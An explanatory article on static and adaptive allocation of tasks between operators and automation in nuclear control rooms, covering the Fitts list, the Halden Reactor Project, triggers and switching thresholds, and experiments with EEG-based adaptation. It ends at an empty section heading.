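# Static and adaptive allocation of function in nuclear control rooms, and the Halden Reactor Project experiments

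## Who does what in a nuclear control room, and what the Halden project is

Function allocation is the assignment of plant functions or tasks to operators, automation or both. In a nuclear power plant, it determines, for instance, whether a person or a controller maintains the water level in a steam generator, and which of them shuts down the reactor when something breaks. Designers usually fix these assignments before the plant runs. A static allocation stays the same throughout operation, while an adaptive allocation changes in response to the situation. Many of the experiments on how nuclear crews work with extensive automation took place at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Halden, Norway, where professional crews operate simulated plants.

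### What the crew does and what the automation does

A control room crew typically has a supervisor, an operator for the reactor side and an operator for the turbine side. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divide the crew's work into four sequential tasks. Monitoring and detection means gathering information to check that the plant is running correctly. Situation assessment means judging whether conditions are acceptable and, if not, finding out why. Response planning means choosing a course of action, and response implementation means carrying it out, for example by starting a pump. Operators who work at screens also have to find and arrange the displays they need.

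Automation works on the same plant at the same time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described its main forms in *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992):

- Closed-loop controllers hold a quantity such as temperature, pressure or flow near a set value, by measuring it and correcting it continuously.
- Automatic sequences carry out a series of steps in order, for one machine, for a group of machines or for a whole start-up or shutdown.
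- Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe in the plant's present state.
- Limitation systems step in when a quantity drifts towards a safety limit, so that the plant does not reach the point of an automatic shutdown.
- Protection systems shut the reactor down (a "scram" or "trip") and start safety equipment once a quantity passes its limit.

Operators can typically switch controllers and sequences to manual, but they have little scope to intervene in protection, where regulators demand very high reliability. The balance between manual and automatic control differs between countries and plants, and it affects what operators do. The IAEA noted that the large-scale introduction of limitation systems in Germany had largely turned control room staff from operators into observers and long-term accident managers.

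The response to a burst steam generator tube shows how the work is divided in practice. In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the core runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. A burst tube lets radioactive water leak into the steam side. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role ...* (2025), a research review by NRC staff, describes the response. The reactor will probably trip automatically, and if it does not, an operator trips it. Operators then follow a procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator. In quick succession, they stop its main feedwater, shut its main steam isolation valve, close its drain and blowdown lines, and send auxiliary feedwater to the other steam generators. Meanwhile, natural circulation, the tendency of hot water to rise and cooler water to sink, moves cooling water past the fuel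 without anyone controlling it.

### The Fitts list

The best-known way of deciding such assignments comes from a 1951 report on the future of air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contained eleven statements about what people did better than the machines of the day and what the machines did better than people. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce all eleven statements, paraphrased below, in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

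| Humans did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
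| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the Fitts list amounts to a design method. Designers break the plant's work into functions, assign each one to people or machines depending on which has the abilities to do it better, and build the plant that way. The IAEA later proposed a more careful version with four classes: functions that must be automatic, functions that are better automatic, functions for humans, and functions to share. Work that needs great speed, or in which an error would have severe consequences, goes into the first class, which is why the protection system handles the reactor trip. The crew diagnoses accidents nobody foresaw. A 1997 survey of practitioners, which de Winter and Dodou cite, found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

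Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious about their list than many who later used it. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and they urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. They also expected pilots who relied too much on the autopilot to lose some skill at manual flying. By 1962 Fitts was calling the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a scientific theory that predicts which functions people will automate. That seems a fair defence of it as a description, but the list is less useful as a guide for designing a control room, because some of the choices it predicts may be mistakes.

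### Why a fixed assignment falls short

One complaint is that machines change. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) put the eleven statements to 249 engineering master's students and to 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries. The respondents judged that machines now surpass humans in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had credited to humans. The survey measured opinion, not performance, but the NRC staff review likewise concludes that modern automation, including artificial intelligence, rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. Because a plant runs for decades, the comparison its designers relied on will go out of date. This is a reason to redo the allocation periodically, but it does not require an allocation that changes from hour to hour.

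A second complaint is about the tasks left to operators. O'Hara and Higgins write that, at worst, designers automate whatever is feasible and cost-effective, and the rest becomes the operators' job by default, whether or not the resulting set of tasks suits them. The IAEA explained that engineers need a precise specification to automate a function, whereas people can cope with a loose one, so designers are tempted to give people whatever has proved hard to specify. Poor specification can also cause trouble later. If designers have not worked out how an automatic system should behave in abnormal conditions, operators may have to take over when it fails, a task for which the IAEA warned they "may be ill-prepared and ill-equipped". Better design practice would fix much of this, again without any need for adaptive allocation.

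No static allocation can deal with variation in demand. A crew may spend hours with little to do and then face several urgent tasks at once. According to O'Hara and Higgins, operators may want more automation when events move too fast for them to proceed step by step, or when other work needs their attention. They may want less when they have information the automation lacks, for example that maintenance staff are about to return a piece of equipment to service. In quiet periods they may want manual work to stay alert and keep in practice. The engineer William Rouse, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, concluded in 1994 that if either a human or a computer could do a task acceptably, there is no need to give it permanently to one of them.

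Some critics reject function allocation altogether. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, which designers often fail to anticipate, rather than simply replacing a human weakness with a machine strength. They advised developers to stop asking "who does what" and to concentrate on making automation a good team member. Their criticism also applies to adaptive allocation, which involves deciding who does what more often. But because adaptive allocation changes the division of work during operation, it also makes coordination between crew and automation harder to neglect.

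### What an adaptive allocation would do

In the burst-tube example, an auxiliary feedwater pump could also fail while the operators are isolating the damaged steam generator. Under a static allocation, the crew would have to finish the isolation steps and deal with the pump as well. Under an adaptive allocation, automation could take over the remaining isolation steps while the operators work out how to keep the other steam generators supplied with water. The steps would go back to the crew once the plant was stable. The NRC staff review suggests this kind of shift for the isolation steps, so that operators can concentrate on higher-level decisions.

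O'Hara and Higgins call each defined division of work a configuration. An adaptive system has at least two configurations, and it moves between them on an operator's command or in response to a trigger, such as high workload or a change in the plant. O'Hara and Higgins do not count the ordinary manual/automatic switch in most plants as adaptive, because operators do not typically use it to manage their own workload.

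The NRC staff review covered 123 publications, of which 111 discussed how to keep people involved when they work with automation. The reviewers found that all 111 favoured changing allocations over static ones. Such complete agreement deserves some suspicion. The publications come from fields that include aviation and robotics, and a count of their positions doesn't measure how large the benefit is or show whether it would appear in a control room.

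### Terms for automation and for its effects on operators

The level of automation is how much of a task automation performs, from none to all. O'Hara and Higgins use five levels for nuclear plants. At the lowest level, operators do everything by hand. In shared operation, operators and automation each do part of the work. In operation by consent, automation acts when operators direct it to. In operation by exception, it acts on its own but needs approval for critical decisions. In autonomous operation, operators monitor it and provide backup where they can.

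The level of automation doesn't distinguish between automating the detection of a fault and automating the response to it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues therefore use the term "degree of automation" for a combined ranking that rises with the level and with how late the automation comes in the chain from sensing to acting. Software that only filters alarms has a lower degree of automation than software that diagnoses the fault and closes the valves.

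Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of the current state of the plant and its automation, what that state means and what will happen next. O'Hara and Higgins, drawing on Mica Endsley's work, write that automation can reduce situation awareness by making operators less vigilant, giving them a passive role instead of an active one, and giving them poorer feedback about what is going on.

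Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited mental capacity. Designers often introduce automation to reduce it, but setting up the automation and taking back control also require work. Too little workload is also a concern, because bored operators pay less attention.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that operators take over more slowly or less well when automation has removed them from active control. O'Hara and Higgins illustrate it with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Its airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. Many researchers expect takeovers to go worse as the degree of automation rises, a prediction known as the routine-failure trade-off. Adaptive allocation may keep operators in practice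 by handing work back to them from time to time, but each handover is a small takeover that can run into the same problem.

### The Halden project

The Halden Reactor Project began in 1958, according to IFE's *OECD NEA Halden HTO Project*. IFE, Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, runs the research under the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. One branch of the project studied nuclear fuel and materials in a research reactor. The other studied people and control rooms, and grew out of a computer programme that the members started in 1967. According to the project's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes in the Human Systems Simulation Laboratory* (2013), operators on regular eight-hour shifts ran the Halden reactor from 1973 to 1975 from an experimental control room with a computer console and colour screens, with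 the conventional control room next door as a backup.

Investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania found that poor presentation of information in the control room had been an important factor, and interest in the Halden studies rose sharply. This led to HAMMLAB, the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory, which opened in 1983 around a full-scope simulator, one that models all the plant systems a control room crew operates. Its early experiments mostly tested computerized aids for detecting and diagnosing faults, with operators from the Halden reactor as participants. After the laboratory moved to larger premises in 1991, researchers turned to more basic questions, including situation awareness and human error. From 2000 the laboratory installed simulators based on Swedish power reactors. In the same period, the project ran experiments with different levels of procedure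 automation because of concern that growing automation would push operators out of the loop.

The reactor shut down in 2018. IFE's *UK joins the Halden HTO project* acknowledges that some people doubted any of the research could continue, but the human factors branch carried on from 2021 as the Halden HTO (Human-Technology-Organisation) Project. Its first period, to 2023, involved twenty organisations from twelve countries and had a budget of 150 million Norwegian kroner. The current period runs from 2024 to 2026 and includes work on small modular reactors, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*. The members pay for the research, and they include both regulators and the companies they regulate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) lists the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, EDF and Rolls-Royce SMR among the participants.

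HAMMLAB now has three full-scope simulators, according to IFE's *HAMMLAB*. They model a pressurized-water plant, a Swedish boiling-water plant and an imagined future plant with twelve small reactor units. Professional crews work in the control room while the research team watches from a gallery, inserts malfunctions and records what happens. This makes the experiments more realistic than studies that use student volunteers and simplified tasks.

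The Halden programme took up adaptive automation late. IFE lists its effects on operators in future plants as a topic for 2021 to 2023, along with operator performance in highly automated plants. Most Halden automation experiments compared amounts of automation that stayed fixed throughout a scenario instead of changing with the crew's situation. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about adaptive allocation. They can show how a crew performs in a given configuration, including when its automation fails, but not whether the crew would notice a planned switch between configurations or whether the switch would come at a useful moment.

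## How an adaptive system decides when to shift work

An adaptive system works in a cycle. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, set out the general pattern. In the example of the burst steam generator tube, the cycle would run as follows:

1. Measure. Instruments record plant data such as pressures and valve positions, and perhaps data about the operators, such as heart rate or the time they take to answer alarms.
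2. Compare. Software checks the measurements against an invoking threshold, the value at which the configuration changes.
3. Change configuration. Automation takes over the remaining isolation steps.
4. Tell the crew. A display shows which steps automation now performs, and why.
5. Hold. The new configuration stays in force for some minimum time.
6. Change back. When the plant is stable or the workload has fallen, the steps return to the operators.

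If an operator commands the change, the operator does the first two steps mentally. Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have focused on what starts an adaptation and written less about how long it should last or what should end it, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements have caused aviation accidents.

Adaptive controllers in engineering adjust their settings to compensate for changes in the system they control. As an aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter, for example, its controller gradually cuts the fuel flow to hold the same speed. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski treat warship crews similarly, changing the division of work to compensate for changes in the operator's mental capacity. An aircraft's weight is easy to calculate, but an operator's workload can't be measured directly. Most triggers for shifting work are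 therefore indirect signs of workload, and they differ in how late and how unreliable they are.

### What can change

Feigh and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change:

- Who does a task. A collision-avoidance system, for example, takes over the flying when another aircraft is so close that human reflexes may be too slow.
- When tasks happen. Airliners hold back minor warnings during take-off and landing so that they don't interrupt the pilots.
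- How people and automation interact. One experimental system for soldiers stops sending them messages at busy times and lets them fetch the messages when they can.
- What information people see. A car's map shows more detail in a city than on a motorway.

Only the first kind is adaptive allocation in the strict sense, but one trigger often sets off several kinds together. When a soldier's workload is high, the messaging system also takes over sorting messages and changes their order. O'Hara and Higgins count all four kinds as configuration changes.

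Authority can also shift while the same agent keeps doing the task. Under operation by consent, automation closes a valve after the operator approves. If the system switches to closing valves without asking, automation still does the same job, but the operator no longer has the final say. Feigh and colleagues write that designers have probably avoided such changes on purpose, because operators rely on automation to behave consistently. They also warn of a double bind when authority and responsibility are split. An operator who is responsible for isolating a steam generator, but cannot change how automation does it, may be unable to meet that responsibility.

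### Configurations and transitions

A system with *n* configurations has *n*(*n* − 1) possible transitions, because it can move from each configuration to any of the *n* − 1 others. Five configurations give 20 transitions. The number grows quickly when several functions can change independently. For example, three functions with three levels of automation each give 27 configurations and 702 transitions.

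Designers can reduce the number of transitions by putting the configurations in order and allowing moves only between neighbours. With *n* configurations, that leaves 2(*n* − 1) transitions, or eight for five configurations. Each one needs a trigger and a message to the crew, and operators have to learn what it changes. A sudden emergency may require a move of several steps at once, which this arrangement does not allow.

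Designers also have to choose between fixing the configurations in advance and letting operators compose them during an event. O'Hara and Higgins point out that operators can train for fixed configurations, but these may not fit the situation exactly. Configurations that operators compose themselves could fit more closely, but would add work during the event and result in combinations that nobody has practised. Offering many configurations is also risky, since aviation research shows that pilots often miss mode changes in their automation.

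### What can trigger a change

O'Hara and Higgins list six classes of trigger for nuclear plants: operator command, operator performance, operator state, system state, events, and hybrids of these. In an earlier report for Idaho National Laboratory, *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014) reviewed the experiments on a similar list of triggers. They asked how each trigger affected performance and whether it would work in the control room of an advanced small reactor, where operators would mostly monitor automation and step in in unforeseen situations.

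An operator command is the simplest trigger to build. It requires no sensors and takes effect as soon as the operator gives it, but it fails when the operator doesn't ask for the change. Selecting a configuration takes attention, and O'Hara and Higgins report that busy operators sometimes skip such actions to save effort. *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an experiment in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to. Le Blanc and Oxstrand found in one process-control study that some operators also prefer to keep work that automation would do better.

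A delegation interface may reduce the effort. It divides the work into packages of different sizes, so an operator can hand over a whole job with one instruction, as a supervisor would to a subordinate, or hand over only part of it. Le Blanc and Oxstrand considered this one of the two most promising approaches, but as of 2014 researchers had not yet shown that it could work for a process as complex as a reactor.

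**Operator performance.** The system tracks operators' errors, missed actions or reaction times and adds automation when performance falls below a set standard. Le Blanc and Oxstrand cite the criticism that this trigger starts the adaptation after the operator needed it, since performance has to drop first. The system also needs frequent operator actions to score, and an operator watching a highly automated plant may do very little for long periods. They therefore thought this method unlikely to be feasible in advanced small reactors.

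Experimenters often make up for the shortage of data by adding a small secondary task, such as watching a gauge. People tend to neglect it as the main task demands more of them, so a decline there can give warning before the main task suffers. De Greef and Arciszewski considered such an artificial task unworkable outside the laboratory. Their naval system instead records both the operator's and the computer's classification of every ship and aircraft nearby. A growing number of disagreements, together with slow reactions when the system points them out, suggests that the operator is falling behind. Either measure alone gave too little data, because significant events were rare and reaction times varied widely. A control room might use a computerized procedure system in a similar way, comparing the steps the crew has marked complete with the state of the plant, though this would reveal little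 about a crew that was busy diagnosing a fault and had no steps to mark.

Physiological sensors can measure an operator's state even when the operator takes no visible action. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers combine the signal's frequency bands into an index of engagement. Heart rate, heart rate variability and pupil dilation serve as signs of workload. These measurements are continuous, but they lag behind changes in workload because the body takes time to react. De Greef and Arciszewski note that an operator who is making an extra effort may show high physiological workload while still performing well, in which case a transfer of work would be unnecessary.

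The same equipment can also help when an operator has too little to do. Some EEG systems lower the level of automation when engagement falls, so that the operator has more work and becomes engaged again. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. Le Blanc and Oxstrand counted EEG measures of engagement as the other promising approach, but advised against using EEG in control rooms at that time because the equipment was intrusive and its signals needed a great deal of analysis. Responses also differ between people, and in the same person from day to day, so the system would need careful calibration for each operator. Inagaki adds that some operators may object to constant monitoring. A system for a crew would also need a way to decide whose state counts, since the reactor operator may be overloaded while the turbine operator is idle.

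**Plant state and events.** A system can also shift work based on the state of the plant instead of the operators. It might change configuration when the reactor reaches a certain power level, or when an event such as a reactor trip occurs. Existing instruments supply the data, and the trigger responds as fast as they do. It can therefore act before workload rises, if designers know that the event will bring a lot of work. But it cannot detect how a particular crew is coping, so it may give a crew help it doesn't need, or fail to help one that is struggling with a combination of minor faults that matches no event on the designers' list. Le Blanc and Oxstrand still recommended event triggers for faults that develop too fast for people to respond, alongside whatever other scheme a plant might use.

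Event triggers differ in how much they let automation do. Inagaki describes an emergency logic, in which automation acts by itself, and an executive logic, in which it prepares the action and a person approves it. A third variant automates only the less critical displays so that operators can concentrate on the most important tasks. The American Aegis naval combat system has modes that resemble the first two. In one, the weapon process is automatic except that an operator must press the fire button. In another, the ship's defences act automatically because there may be no time for a person to intervene.

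De Greef and Arciszewski also distinguish between global and local aiding. Global aiding relieves an operator who has too much to do overall. Local aiding takes over one neglected item whose deadline is close, such as an approaching aircraft that nobody has identified by the time it comes within a set distance. The operator may be distracted rather than overloaded. In a plant, local aiding might close the drain line of a damaged steam generator if the crew had overlooked it, and leave every other step to them. It disturbs the crew less than a general change of configuration, and the system triggers it using the time and the valve position instead of an estimate of the operator's mental state.

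**Models of workload.** A model can estimate workload from the situation without measuring the operator. De Greef and Arciszewski's model uses the share of time in which the operator is occupied, the difficulty of the information, and the number of switches between tasks. They tested it on eighteen students who identified contacts (ships and aircraft) on a simulated naval display. The three scenarios had 9, 19 and 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved as hostile. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. That supports using simple counts to estimate workload, but the number of contacts and their difficulty rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A model describes a typical operator, so it will misjudge one who is unusually tired or skilled. O'Hara and Higgins don't treat models as a separate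 class of trigger, because a model can provide input to a trigger of any other kind.

Because each signal is ambiguous, many researchers favour hybrid systems that combine them. The result depends on how the signals are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that a heart-rate trigger and a performance trigger each detect 80% of real overloads, that each gives a false signal in 10% of normal periods, and that their errors are independent. If the system requires both signals, it must wait for the slower one and detects only 64% of overloads, but it makes false changes in only 1% of normal periods. If either signal is enough, it detects 96% of overloads but makes false changes in 19% of normal periods. The gain would be smaller whenever both signals fail for the same reason.

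Le Blanc and Oxstrand found no trigger that the evidence consistently favoured. Most experiments had compared a single trigger with fixed levels of automation, often only fully manual and fully automatic control. Very few had compared triggers with each other.

### Thresholds, flipping and hold times

An adaptive system can work badly even with a good measurement if its threshold is badly set. O'Hara and Higgins describe a reading that drifts back and forth across the threshold every few seconds, changing the configuration each time. They expect this problem to be worse with physiological measures, which can rise and fall quickly. Consistent with this, Lagu, Landry and Yoo (2013), in *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types*, found that a heart-rate trigger moved work between person and automation many more times than a performance trigger.

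The table below applies two switching rules to an example in which all the numbers are invented. Once a minute, the system reads a workload index that runs from 0 to 100. In the "normal" configuration operators carry out the isolation steps, and in the "assisted" configuration automation does. The first rule uses a single threshold of 70. The second switches to assisted at 75 or above and back to normal at 55 or below, and it keeps any new configuration for at least five minutes.

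| Minute | Workload index | Single threshold of 70 | Thresholds of 75 and 55, with hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | 72 | Assisted | Normal |
| 3 | 68 | Normal | Normal |
| 4 | 73 | Assisted | Normal |
| 5 | 69 | Normal | Normal |
| 6 | 74 | Assisted | Normal |
| 7 | 77 | Assisted | Assisted |
| 8 | 71 | Assisted | Assisted |
| 9 | 54 | Normal | Assisted |
| 10 | 76 | Assisted | Assisted |
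| 11 | 66 | Normal | Assisted |
| 12 | 58 | Normal | Assisted |
| 13 | 53 | Normal | Normal |
| 14 | 57 | Normal | Normal |

The single threshold changes the configuration eight times in fourteen minutes, while the second rule changes it only twice. Without its hold time, the second rule would have made four changes, because a brief dip to 54 at minute 9 would have returned the steps to the crew for one minute. However, the second rule brings help at minute 7 instead of minute 2, so if the reading of 72 reflected a real overload, the crew went without help for five minutes. Using a five-minute running average with the single threshold is a weaker remedy, since it would still cause four changes and help would first arrive at minute 6.

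For simplicity, the readings in the table don't respond to the switch. In a real control room they should, because the switch is meant to reduce the crew's workload, and this creates a second source of flipping. Suppose demand is steady and the index is at 78. Automation takes over the steps, which lowers the index by 15 points to 63. With a single threshold of 70, the system then hands the steps back, the index returns to 78, and the cycle repeats. With thresholds of 75 and 55, automation keeps the steps when the index falls to 63. In general, the gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the drop in the index that the switch causes. If automation lowered the index by 25 points, a gap of 20 would be too small, and only the hold time would limit the flipping, to one change every five minutes.

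A wide gap, though, may leave operators with too little to do. If a crew's index settles at 60 after the peak has passed, the crew will stay in the assisted configuration indefinitely, although a reading of 60 would never have started it. The same reading can also go with either configuration, depending on what happened earlier, so operators need a display that shows the current division of work because they can't infer it from how busy they feel.

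Experiments offer only rough guidance on how long a configuration should last. Inagaki cites one in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. Other studies of short cycles found benefits as well as costs. Lagu, Landry and Yoo ran their adaptive system for 30 minutes to see whether the level of automation would settle, but it did not. They took this as evidence that adaptation remains useful over longer periods, though it could equally mean that the system kept reacting to its own changes. Reviewers would have little guidance for judging an adaptive nuclear design, since Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, found the NRC's review guidance insufficient for both configurations and triggers.

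A minimum hold should presumably apply only to the automatic triggers. An operator who sees that the assisted configuration is wrong, or that the automation has failed, can't wait five minutes for control. O'Hara and Higgins list an override among the controls that an adaptive system may need.

### Who should have the authority to switch

Many designers hold that people must always have final authority over automation, a principle called human-centred automation. Under this principle, an adaptive system may recommend a change but only an operator may make it. The main objection, which Rouse raised in 1988 and Inagaki quotes, is that somebody with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Operator command is therefore least dependable when the crew most needs relief. If the system triggers the change, operators have no added work at the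 moment of the switch, but O'Hara and Higgins warn that the change may distract or disorient them, and performance may drop for a while as a result. If the trigger is unreliable, operators also have to monitor it, which is a new task.

One compromise is for the system to recommend changes that operators can refuse, but evaluating the recommendations takes effort. Le Blanc and Oxstrand cite an experiment in which people did better when the computer's changes were mandatory than when they were suggestions.

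Inagaki argued that when to shift authority from a person to a computer depends on the time available, using an aborted take-off as an example. The pilot should stop if an engine fails before the aircraft reaches a critical speed and continue if it fails later. Near that speed, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the failure, decide and act. Inagaki compared the expected losses from wrong and late decisions, allowing for false alarms and for pilots who hesitate. He concluded that the pilot should have authority well below the critical speed, but that the computer should have it very close to that speed if the pilot may hesitate. Between these two ranges, the choice depends on the circumstances. A display that showed whether to continue or abort, instead of only reporting an engine failure, would strengthen the case for leaving the decision with the pilot. In later experiments,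 however, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did.

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki studied the same question for a burst steam generator tube in 2001, in a computer simulation that Inagaki summarises. The task was to shut off flow through a pipe. Automation could wait for approval, act unless the operator vetoed it within a limited time, or act and then inform the operator. The veto arrangement finished the task soonest on average, while acting first and informing afterwards gave the lowest workload, so the best arrangement depended on whether the designer wanted to minimise time or workload. The simulation involved no real operators, so it could not show whether a crew would have noticed a wrong action in time to veto it.

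Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, made the dispute more precise by separating two errors, which they call case alpha and case beta. In case alpha, the situation requires an action and the person doesn't take it. In case beta, the person takes or is about to take an action that the situation makes wrong. In their driving examples, a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply is in case alpha, and a driver who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car is in case beta. For either error, the computer can warn the driver or intervene directly, by braking or by resisting the steering wheel.

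For an omitted action, a warning prevents the accident only if three things happen. The computer must recognise the danger, it must recognise that the driver isn't acting, and the driver must respond. Inagaki and Sheridan treat the computer's two judgements as independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(prevention by warning) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)

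Direct intervention removes the last factor, so it prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.80 for the three factors, a warning would prevent 74% of accidents and intervention would prevent 93%.

The computer will also sometimes classify a safe situation as dangerous. This error is equally likely whether the computer warns or intervenes, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver, whereas needless emergency braking may cause a collision from behind. When danger is rare, false interventions can easily outnumber correct ones. If, again with invented numbers, the computer checks 100,000 situations in which nobody is acting, 100 of them are dangerous, and it classifies 2% of the safe ones as dangerous, it would intervene correctly about 93 times and wrongly about 1,960 times. In a plant, a wrong intervention might isolate a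 healthy steam generator and take away one of the crew's means of cooling the reactor. The computer could wait for more data before judging, but then a warning would leave the person less time to respond.

Inagaki and his colleagues compared warnings and interventions in a driving simulator, using a computer that made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept automation that does what they have failed to do, and resist automation that stops them from doing what they want. This is plausible because a driver who has failed to act usually has no competing plan for the automation to overrule, while one who is changing lanes has made a decision, possibly for reasons that the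 computer can't detect.

The reluctance would also be sensible with a real computer, which can make mistakes. The computer can tell whether a driver is braking by checking the brakes, but to stop a lane change in time it has to infer the driver's intention beforehand, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, so it will be wrong more often. Inagaki and Sheridan's remedy is to stiffen the steering wheel without locking it, so that a determined driver can still turn it. This gives up some protection, because a driver who is wrong can turn it too.

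Nuclear plants already give automation authority over both errors in a few well-defined cases, through protection systems and interlocks. An adaptive system would extend that authority to less clearly defined situations, such as when an operator seems overloaded. Much of a plant crew's work allows minutes for a response, unlike driving, so automation could announce that it is about to take over the isolation steps and proceed only if nobody objects. According to Inagaki, some combat aircraft use a faster version of this sequence, in which the computer warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

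## Experiments that compare adaptive with static allocation

An experiment that compares an adaptive system only with manual work can't show whether changing the allocation helps. Le Blanc and Oxstrand point out that automation generally improves performance as long as it doesn't fail. Automation alone may therefore explain why an adaptive system outperforms manual work.

A 2010 experiment by Shaw and colleagues, which O'Hara and Higgins describe, has this weakness. Students controlled three drones, using the unarmed ones to identify hostile targets for an armed one to attack. In the manual condition, they set the routes and aimed and launched the weapons themselves. In a second condition, they could also call up scripts that carried out a task such as targeting. A third condition added fully autonomous operation, in which they only had to approve weapon launches. The students performed much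 better as they got more options, and Shaw and colleagues took this as support for adaptive automation. But no group worked with the scripts permanently switched on, so the scripts alone might have produced the same gain. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to deal with events that the automation couldn't handle.

The problem is even clearer in a 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell. Their system helped people control four drones whenever brain, heart and eye measurements indicated high workload. Performance was 50% better than without help. The help included slowing the targets, which would presumably have made the task easier at any time.

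A fair test therefore needs a static condition with the same automation. Ideally it also includes an intermediate level of automation, which is often a designer's real alternative to an adaptive system. Few experiments have tested this level.

Each person in a yoked control group gets the configuration changes that a partner in the adaptive group triggered, at the same moments. Both have the same amount of automation and the same number of switches, but the switches are matched only to the partner's state. This comparison isolates the value of good timing, while comparison with a static condition tests whether changing the allocation is worthwhile at all.

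### Switching according to brain activity

*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reports the best-controlled test of timing. O'Hara and Higgins cite what is evidently the same experiment as "Sebok et al. (2003)", but their reference list has no such work. Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2003) published the journal version, *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation on performance*, which does not list Sebok as an author.

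Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a cross, while counting the high tones in a stream of high and low ones. Automation could take over the tracking but not the counting. Software calculated an EEG index of engagement from three frequency bands:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta activity (13–22 Hz) tends to increase as people become more engaged in a task, while alpha (8–13 Hz) and theta (4–8 Hz) activity tends to decrease. Every two seconds, the software averaged the index over the previous 20 seconds and compared that average with the person's average at rest.

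Twelve students formed the adaptive group. In one 16-minute trial, the system used negative feedback, giving them manual control of the tracking task when their engagement fell below the resting average and automating the task when engagement rose above it. In another trial it used positive feedback, which did the reverse and so gave disengaged students even less to do. Twelve yoked students went through the same sequences of switches as their partners in the adaptive group, and the other twelve got a similar number of switches at random times.

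Averaged over both trials, tracking error was 8.55 in the adaptive group, 23% lower than the yoked group's 11.06, and 10.45 in the random group. This advantage came from negative feedback, under which the adaptive group tracked better than any group did in any other trial. The students tracked by hand for about the same total time under both feedback rules, so extra automation can't explain the difference between the rules. The adaptive group also counted the tones better, scoring 94.3, against 87.3 for the yoked group and 85.0 for the random group. On a standard workload questionnaire, where higher scores mean more workload, the adaptive group averaged 63.7, the yoked group 88.0 and the random group 88.5.

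With only twelve people in each group, the difference in tracking error barely reached statistical significance, though the difference in workload was much clearer. The bigger limitation is that no group had a fixed allocation. Under negative feedback, the task switched between the person and the computer about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. For the yoked and random groups, the switches were unrelated to how they were doing, which may itself have been tiring. Prinzel and colleagues showed that well-timed switches are better than badly timed ones, but a person who kept the task throughout, or never had it, might have done just as well overall. Such rapid switching would also be hard to reproduce in a plant, where a valve or pump can take longer than 14 seconds to have a visible effect.

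Timing also affected performance in two other experiments. *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2004) used the same index while people looked for a green letter K that appeared among other symbols once a minute for 40 minutes. Le Blanc and Oxstrand count this as a second case in which EEG-based switching beat a yoked control. They also cite a 1999 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn that used a model of workload instead of sensors. People performed best when automation increased with predicted workload, and less well when it increased in quiet periods.

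### Switching according to performance

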